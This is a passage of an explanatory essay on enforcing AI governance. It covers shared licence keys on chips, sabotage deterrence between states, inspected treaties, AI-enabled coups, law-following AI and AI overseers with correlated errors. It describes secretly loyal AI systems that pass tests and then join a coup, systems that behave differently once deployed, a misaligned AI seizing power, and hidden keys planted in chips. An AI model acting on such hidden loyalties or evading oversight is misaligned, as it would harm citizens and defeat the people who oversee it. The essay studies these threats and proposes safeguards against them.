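When the holders share a weakness, adding more of them reduces the risk of misuse far less than making them more independent. Going from five holders to nine lowers the risk from 5.8% to 5.1%, while keeping five and halving the chance of the shared event lowers it to 3.3%. Five agencies of one government are not really independent if the president can dismiss all their directors, and five companies may not be if they all rent from the same cloud provider.

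What happens when nobody signs also matters. In the example, the system keeps running until three holders agree to stop it. With Petrie's licences, the chips stop unless somebody renews the licences. If three of five holders must approve each renewal, any three can stop the system by refusing. If all five must approve, any one can stop it. Requiring all five would also cause accidental shutdowns, because if each holder has a 90% chance of signing on time, all five will do so only 59% of the time.

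Ansari describes proposals in which all or a majority of a chosen set of governments would have to approve large training runs. He considers such shared control speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and nobody has settled who should hold the keys or what should happen when a holder does not respond.

### Who makes and installs the keys

Each holder signs with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a matching public key stored inside it. In Petrie's design, the manufacturer builds the public keys permanently into the chip, and whoever chooses them decides whose signatures the chip will accept. The security features of Nvidia's H100 already depend on keys fused into it at the factory.

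A dishonest manufacturer could add a sixth key that works alone, so somebody else could control the switch even if the five holders followed every procedure. A dishonest organisation that generated all five secret keys could keep copies. If a later software update can change how the chip checks licences, whoever approves updates has a kind of master key. In the calculation above, each of these is an event that captures all five holders at once.

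Ansari considers tampering with a chip's design or the factory that makes it a more serious threat than attacks on finished chips. A state with an advanced laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits, but it cannot realistically do this to the thousands of chips that frontier training requires. If it compromises the design or the factory, it can alter an entire production run at once.

As a precaution, each holder can generate its own secret key and never share it. The manufacturer can also use a published design for the security circuits, so that outsiders can look for hidden keys. Inspectors can then pick chips at random and take them apart to see whether they match the design. If 1% of the chips have been altered, testing 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the inspectors can recognise the alteration.

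Somebody has to inspect the inspectors, which seems to bring back the regress, but the holders do not all have to trust the same inspector. If the United States and China each choose their own sample of chips and test it in their own laboratory, neither has to believe the other. A country without such a laboratory would have to rely on a country that has one. Inspectors also need access to the factory, or at least chips from it, and the government that controls the territory can refuse.

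### Threats of sabotage between states

No court can send officers to close an American or Chinese government data centre. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. The first state to have it might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals would have strong reasons to attack the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

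The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on how exposed AI projects are. Large data centres give off a lot of heat and are hard to hide underground, and many developers have weak security. A rival could start by secretly spoiling a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the site. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAIM a state strikes first to stop a rival's AI project, which Hendrycks compares to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

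Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a form of mutual enforcement that mostly lets states stop a rival's AI project, not take it over. But a state that can wreck a rival's data centres may be tempted to use that threat to demand something else, such as a better trade deal. MAIM also gives no power to states that cannot carry out such an attack, so the few powerful governments that can would have to worry only about one another.

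#### Detecting a bid for dominance

To sabotage the right project, a state has to know what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold's critique in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that this is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and prepare an attack when China is only expanding its cloud services. It might also miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. DeepSeek's success surprised senior American officials even though they had been watching Chinese AI for years. Progress could also be too fast to follow, or spread over too many laboratories. The spying needed to track it could itself provoke a conflict, because a spy who can monitor a project can often steal from it.

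False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large projects are real bids for dominance. A spy agency detects 90% of these and wrongly raises the alarm over 5% of the others. It will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They add that MAIM includes measures to improve that information, such as data centre inspections and regular talks about what each side would treat as a threat. The reply is partly fair, since rival states would spy on one another anyway. But Hendrycks and Khoja also think that states will not accept inspections until they have a strong reason to, and they expect the threat of sabotage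 to provide one. The most dangerous period might then come first, when states are already making threats but still know little about one another.

Critics have also complained that MAIM does not say clearly what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that one trigger could be AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the proposed international agreement, has argued that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Even if they are right, satellite images cannot show whether people or AI systems are directing the research, because the data centre looks much the same from outside. Detecting this trigger would therefore require people or monitoring equipment inside the project.

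They add that threats do not have to be precise. The United States has indicated that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down its power grid. However, although a state knows when it is attacking a power grid, it may not know which of its ordinary research projects another state will consider intolerable.

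#### Keeping the conflict limited

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM could become very unstable if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage. The only remaining threat would then be a missile strike, so a state might have to choose between letting its rival win and starting a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states agree on a ladder of responses, starting with mild sabotage, and avoid making their projects too hard to attack. They argue that strong defences would slow a project down, and that a state that built them anyway while refusing to negotiate would reveal that it was aiming for dominance. But developers also need good security to stop criminals from stealing their models, and many of the measures that keep out thieves also keep out saboteurs. Better security therefore does not show that a state is aiming for dominance.

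#### Making the threat matter

The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. The state would lose about as much by giving up its project as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well continue.

We can put illustrative numbers on this. Suppose success is worth 100 to the state, an attempt costs it 10, and giving up is worth 0. If s is the chance that sabotage stops the project, the state will try whenever

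100(1 − s) − 10 > 0,

which means that sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time to deter it. If failure also brings sanctions that cost the state 40, the condition for trying becomes

100(1 − s) − 10 − 40s > 0,

and sabotage has to work only about 64% of the time. Deterrence is therefore much easier if the rival can do more than destroy the project. But further punishment also carries a greater risk of war, which may make the threat less believable.

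Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop every attempt. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on defence, which leaves less for research, and it may choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. They also reject Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's objection that a state might not know who had sabotaged its project. Under MAIM the threat comes before any attack, so it can work even if nobody can identify the attacker afterwards. This is a good answer about deterrence, but it does not address escalation. A state that does not know why its AI project failed may retaliate against the wrong country.

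### A treaty with inspectors

States could instead agree on limits and let inspectors check them. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team have drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside a monitored data centre. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

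The numbers are reasonably consistent. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, sixteen H100s would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. But algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years, and the sixteen chips could do that in under three months. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms too. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, but inspectors would find it far harder to monitor than chips.

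One clear advantage of a treaty over MAIM is that everybody knows in advance what counts as a breach, and inspectors from several countries can confirm it. This makes it easier for other parties to act together, as it did when the breach was a tax that Parliament never approved. A state that stays within the limits can also expect its rivals to leave its data centres alone.

The draft relies on ordinary pressure for enforcement. Members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could disrupt a project if those failed. This would probably work against most countries. The United States and China buy so much of what other countries sell that either could seriously harm them by closing its market, and together they could stop most projects by force.

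That would also give the two a great deal of power over everyone else. They would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and other states would join only later, if at all. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They may be right, but a smaller country would still have good reason to ask for a seat on the council, or a key of its own, before it let the inspectors in.

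If the United States or China broke the treaty, the main enforcer would be the other one. A council that starts with two members has no neutral majority to settle an accusation by one against the other. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would be no better able to force a great power to comply, because it works with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a reactor itself. Enforcing the treaty against a great power would therefore rely on the same threats as MAIM, though with better information and an agreed list of breaches.

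The other treaty members might also have very little time to respond. Suppose a great power expels the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s. At the same rate as before, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the legal limit, in about twelve days. The other members would know at once that something was wrong, but sanctions usually take much longer than twelve days to hurt. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan in which states would dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them. A state that left the treaty might then need ten years or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips because people could safely go on using them to run existing AI models.

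Shared licences could give the other members more time without destroying the chips. Every chip in a monitored data centre would need regular approval from several countries, so the chips would soon stop working if a government expelled the inspectors. The government could try to alter them, but altering thousands by hand would take a long time. This may be the best use for shared keys, although the technology is years away and each great power would have to accept that others could switch off its machines.

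Other countries already have some leverage. If a great power broke the agreement, the Netherlands could stop ASML from supplying and servicing that country's chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could stop TSMC from making chips for it. A great power cannot easily replace what these two countries sell, whereas Antigua could not hurt the United States by closing its small market. But both countries also depend on great powers. Taiwan, for example, relies on American weapons, so it would find it very hard to act against the United States. A great power with a large stock of working chips could also continue training for years before it needed more.

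## What changes when AI systems do the enforcing

Nearly every control on chips and data centres depends on people who could refuse to carry it out. Dutch engineers might keep servicing a chipmaking machine after a ban, and police officers might refuse to enter a data centre. Rulers face the same difficulty because, as Hobbes and Hume recognised, their power rests on the opinions of the people who use force for them. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police, officials and engineers, a ruler would no longer need many of those people or their consent.

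### The loss of refusal

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two checks that make a government pay attention to its people. A government cannot treat its soldiers and police, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. The population can also protest or revolt. Automated forces would weaken both checks, and better surveillance might let a government stop unrest before it grew.

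As early as 2014, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* warned that an army of robot soldiers could tempt leaders to take over the government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a dictator could use totally loyal drones and robots to put down uprisings.

Suppose a president needs ten army units to close the legislature unlawfully, and the plan fails if any of them refuses. If each commander has an 80% chance of obeying and decides independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but the president still cannot be sure they will all obey.

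Now suppose the ten units run copies of the same AI system. They will probably all obey or all refuse. If the system does whatever the president tells it, the plan will almost certainly go ahead. If it has only a 1% chance of obeying such an order, the legislature is safer than it was with human commanders. Automation does not necessarily make abuse easier, but it replaces ten decisions with one, and whoever trains the system strongly influences that decision.

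The same is true outside the army. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 because more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. If AI systems did most of a company's research, such a letter would worry its leaders much less, whether they were a cautious board or a reckless chief executive.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson also discussed in a long interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three routes:

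- A head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him. He can do this openly, perhaps by presenting it as a way to save money or lives.
- The leaders of an AI project build systems that are secretly loyal to them. Military robots might pass every security test, for example, and then take part in a coup once the army had deployed them.
- A few people in a company or government get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or hacking. They use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

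*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of the third route, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system and begin to use it for their own ends. Outsiders would find this especially hard to notice because the company has not released the system. By contrast, a general who wants an army loyal to himself has to buy it under a contract that a legislature can read.

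Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers adopt and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Rules against misuse are probably the weakest of these safeguards on their own, because a chief executive who can order engineers to remove a rule is not bound by it. Sharing access and using several suppliers are forms of distributed enforcement. If three companies each supply a third of an army's drones, and one company's drones are secretly loyal to the plotters of a coup, those drones might have to fight the other two-thirds. But De Bruin found that rival forces stopped coups partly because their members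 had positions to defend. Drones have no such positions, so either their developers would have to train them to resist a coup or someone outside the plot would have to be able to order them to.

### Machines, rivals and time

Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument mostly concerns AI systems more capable than today's. There are several good reasons to doubt that such a coup would be easy.

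Enforcement by AI systems still depends on human workers. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) define an AI agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer. That does not include repairing a tank or loading a lorry. They also point out that a coup is worth less to its leader if workers resist, because he needs a functioning economy.

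But a plotter may need to replace only some people with AI systems. Suppose a general needs 10,000 soldiers to seize the capital, but only 5,000 of his 100,000 would follow him while the rest stay in their barracks. He fails. If drones let each soldier do the work of three, he needs fewer than 3,400 and can succeed with an army that is still mostly human. Afterwards he can threaten mechanics and power-station workers, who will find it hard to resist unless many of them refuse together.

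The general gains much less if the other soldiers have drones too and are willing to use them. Rival AI systems could also help legislators and journalists spot a plot early. Exclusive access is therefore dangerous only if the plotters are far enough ahead. Developers often have some lead because they can use new models before anyone else, but a lead of a few months may not be enough to overthrow a state unless AI is improving very quickly. A good AI model also will not protect a parliament from armed drones unless somebody on its side controls some force.

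Armed forces also tend to adopt new technology slowly, and legislatures can refuse to pay for it. This could leave people in important jobs for years after AI systems became able to do them. A war, or the fear that a rival was automating faster, could shorten this delay. Even so, the delay would be valuable because a country could decide who should control its automated forces while it still had human soldiers to enforce the decision.

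Plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the paper, argues that people who used AI to take over a country could not easily use other people to control the AI at the same time. A misaligned system might then take power for itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes the related weakness that a cyberattack can either disable a country's military power or give the attacker control of it. At most, these risks would deter cautious plotters.

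### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If AI systems replace people who could refuse orders, one answer is to build systems that also refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order them to. They call agents without this constraint "AI henchmen".

O'Keefe and his co-authors compare an AI henchman to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because he might suffer for breaking it. A henchman would obey the law only to keep its boss out of trouble. A law-following agent would act as though the law created real obligations, which is how Hart thought officials treat their legal system's basic rules. O'Keefe and his co-authors think designers can aim for this behaviour without first settling whether an AI system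 has beliefs or intentions.

A prison example shows why punishment after the event may not be enough. A warden forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. But if an AI system running the prison does the same, he may have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, it deceived the medical staff, and the state may be immune.

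More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they disagreed about how well lawsuits could control private companies' AI agents, but few disputed that lawsuits would deter government AI agents less than they deter human officials, who can fear prison and disgrace. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that before a government gives agents any power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when somebody tells them not to.

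An AI system that reliably follows the law could be a better safeguard than human conscience, since soldiers have often obeyed unlawful orders. But people sometimes refuse orders that are lawful but cruel. In the South African case, the government eventually found a method that the highest court would accept. A police force that strictly followed the law might then have enforced the government's racial policies more thoroughly than human officers, some of whom could have chosen not to enforce them.

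Lawfare notes that people also resent perfect enforcement of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators may never have intended some rules to apply so strictly. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an AI agent should probably not obey every law perfectly, and that legal systems may need some disobedience to develop. Someone then has to decide which laws the agent may break.

### Who controls what the system refuses

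Somebody must also decide how an AI agent should interpret the law. An agent that relied on its own judgement might reach conclusions that few lawyers would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance that somebody will bribe the judge or that the president will pardon the offender. But courts never hear cases about many of the rules that bind the executive.

The US president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If the government's AI agents had to accept them, he could get around a refusal by having a lawyer declare the order lawful. If the agents could reject them, the agents' designers might have more say over the law than an elected president. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open. They also worry that a single district judge might change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, so they suggest giving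 such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. The panels would spread out the power to interpret the law, but not the power to make the agents follow that interpretation.

The developer who trains the system has more direct control. The developer could train it to refuse unlawful orders from everyone else but obey the developer's own, so other people need to test it. If they give it 3,000 unlawful orders and it refuses them all, they can be about 95% confident that it would obey fewer than one in 1,000 orders of the same kind. But they learn little about situations they did not test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a system might behave well during training and then act differently once it has good evidence that it is in real use. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) treats the technical feasibility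 of law-following AI as a separate question from whether the proposal makes legal sense.

Even a system that passes every test may behave differently later if somebody can change it. Suppose the president orders the army's AI system to arrest the opposition, and it refuses. He then orders a technician to retrain it or install a different system that will comply. If the technician obeys, the whole army may be ready to carry out the arrests by evening. If human soldiers refused, he would have to replace thousands of them, and the replacements might refuse too.

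Congress could make it illegal to install an AI system that does not follow the law, but somebody would have to enforce that law against the president. If AI systems enforced it, somebody could retrain them too, so the regress returns. Whoever can retrain or replace all the enforcers, and cannot be stopped, has the position Hobbes gave to the sovereign.

Sharing that power could avoid this result. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that run an AI agent only if a certifying body has approved it as law-following. A single certifying body would be the new top of the chain, but a shared key could require approval from, say, a court, a committee of the legislature and the defence ministry. This works much better if nothing can capture all the holders at once, so they should probably not rely on the same AI system for advice about what to approve.

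A shared key would still leave very few people who could refuse. A plotter who once had to win over tens of thousands of soldiers might have to bribe or threaten only two or three officials. One precaution would be to announce every change to what the system will obey perhaps thirty days before it takes effect, so that others have time to respond. But an army cannot wait thirty days to repair a flaw that an enemy is already exploiting. Emergency repairs would need a quicker procedure, which plotters would try to use for their own changes.

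### AI systems that watch other AI systems

Even a constraint that nobody has tampered with needs monitoring, and people cannot check everything a large AI workforce does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the usual solution of giving the job to another, cheaper AI system. According to the paper, these overseers will probably be less accurate than more expensive oversight, and typically weaker than the systems they watch.

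Using several overseers helps if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a group of ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The ten judges therefore provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth

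n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With ten judges this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth about 4.6, and no number of them would be worth as much as five.

Shared errors matter even with two overseers. Suppose each misses 10% of breaches. If their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of breaches. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, both will miss about 2.9%. If one overseer is an exact copy of the other, both will miss the same 10%.

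Better models may make this problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that comes from being right more often. Its preliminary analysis suggests that using a different model architecture may not prevent this. A government that buys from several companies may therefore get systems that are less independent of one another than it expects.

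These studies measured shared mistakes rather than shared disloyalty. Ten systems could all misread a contract without any of them working for a plotter, and systems from rival companies are unlikely to be secretly loyal to the same person or group. The risk is greater when one company supplies both the workers and the overseers, because both could have the same flaw or secret loyalty.

Overseers can also be too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by AI overseers on compliance tasks and found that elaborate records of how somebody had done the work led some of them to confidently reject correct work. A single label removed part of this effect. People had worried instead that explanations would make such overseers gullible.

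This matters more if an overseer can punish automatically. If it checks a million actions a day and wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it will stop a thousand permitted actions daily. The obvious remedy is to let someone override it, but that person could then sell exemptions or save them for friends, as a health inspector could if allowed to overlook breaches.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. People can check a few hundred cases carefully even when they cannot check millions. A court, a legislature and a company could each keep its own secret set, so nobody could train an overseer to pass all of them.

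### Cheaper enforcement among equals

AI could also help mutual enforcement by making breaches easier to detect and failures to punish them harder to hide. A small country without much of an intelligence agency could use AI to compare satellite images, customs records and electricity use. Several countries that reached the same conclusion from their own evidence could act together with more confidence.

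AI inspectors might also reduce the conflict between monitoring and secrecy. Two rival states could jointly build a system that examines a data centre's records and reports only whether the owner has broken an agreed limit. They could then erase the system, whereas a human inspector could not forget the secrets they had learned. Each state would first have to be satisfied that the AI inspector had no hidden loyalty and no way to send out any other information.

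Verifiable commitments could help with a problem Hobbes raised, that a ruler who can release himself from a law is not bound by it. Suppose the United States and China signed a treaty under which each ran certain weapons on AI systems that neither could alter without the other's signature. Each could then show the other that its weapons would not break the treaty. To break it, someone would have to get around the signature requirement, not just change his mind, so the commitment would be only as strong as that safeguard.

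O'Keefe and colleagues suggest something similar for trade. A government's AI agents could refuse to deal with any agent without an ID showing that it had passed tests of whether it follows the law. This resembles the model of medieval merchants who checked a judge's record before doing business. An AI agent could check an ID in a fraction of a second, so the second-order problem of getting everybody to check would be much smaller. If several bodies issued the IDs, no single one could decide who was allowed to trade.

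Monitoring is useful only to people who can act on what it finds. The fishermen at Bodrum could see the trawlers in their waters without AI, but they needed something to withhold from the trawlers' owners. Easier monitoring can also help people enforce a bad rule. The White Citizens' Councils could have used it to find every shopkeeper who quietly served customers the Councils wanted turned away.

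### What each outcome would require

A ruler could command without many people's consent only if AI systems did enough of the fighting, policing and administration that the remaining people could not stop him by refusing to take part. The systems would not have to replace every soldier or official. But he or a small group would have to control which orders most of them obeyed, and they would have to work reliably without turning on him. Anyone else with comparable force would also have to be unable to respond in time.

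For AI to strengthen mutual enforcement, the parties would need overseers that do not all fail together, and a way to check after each update which systems the others were actually running. They would have to share the power to retrain those systems. Each party, or enough of them together, would also need force, compute or money to use against a member that broke the rules.

These outcomes could occur together. Two governments could use AI to rule without their soldiers' consent and also to verify a treaty between themselves. Each government would then be accountable to the other but not to its own people.
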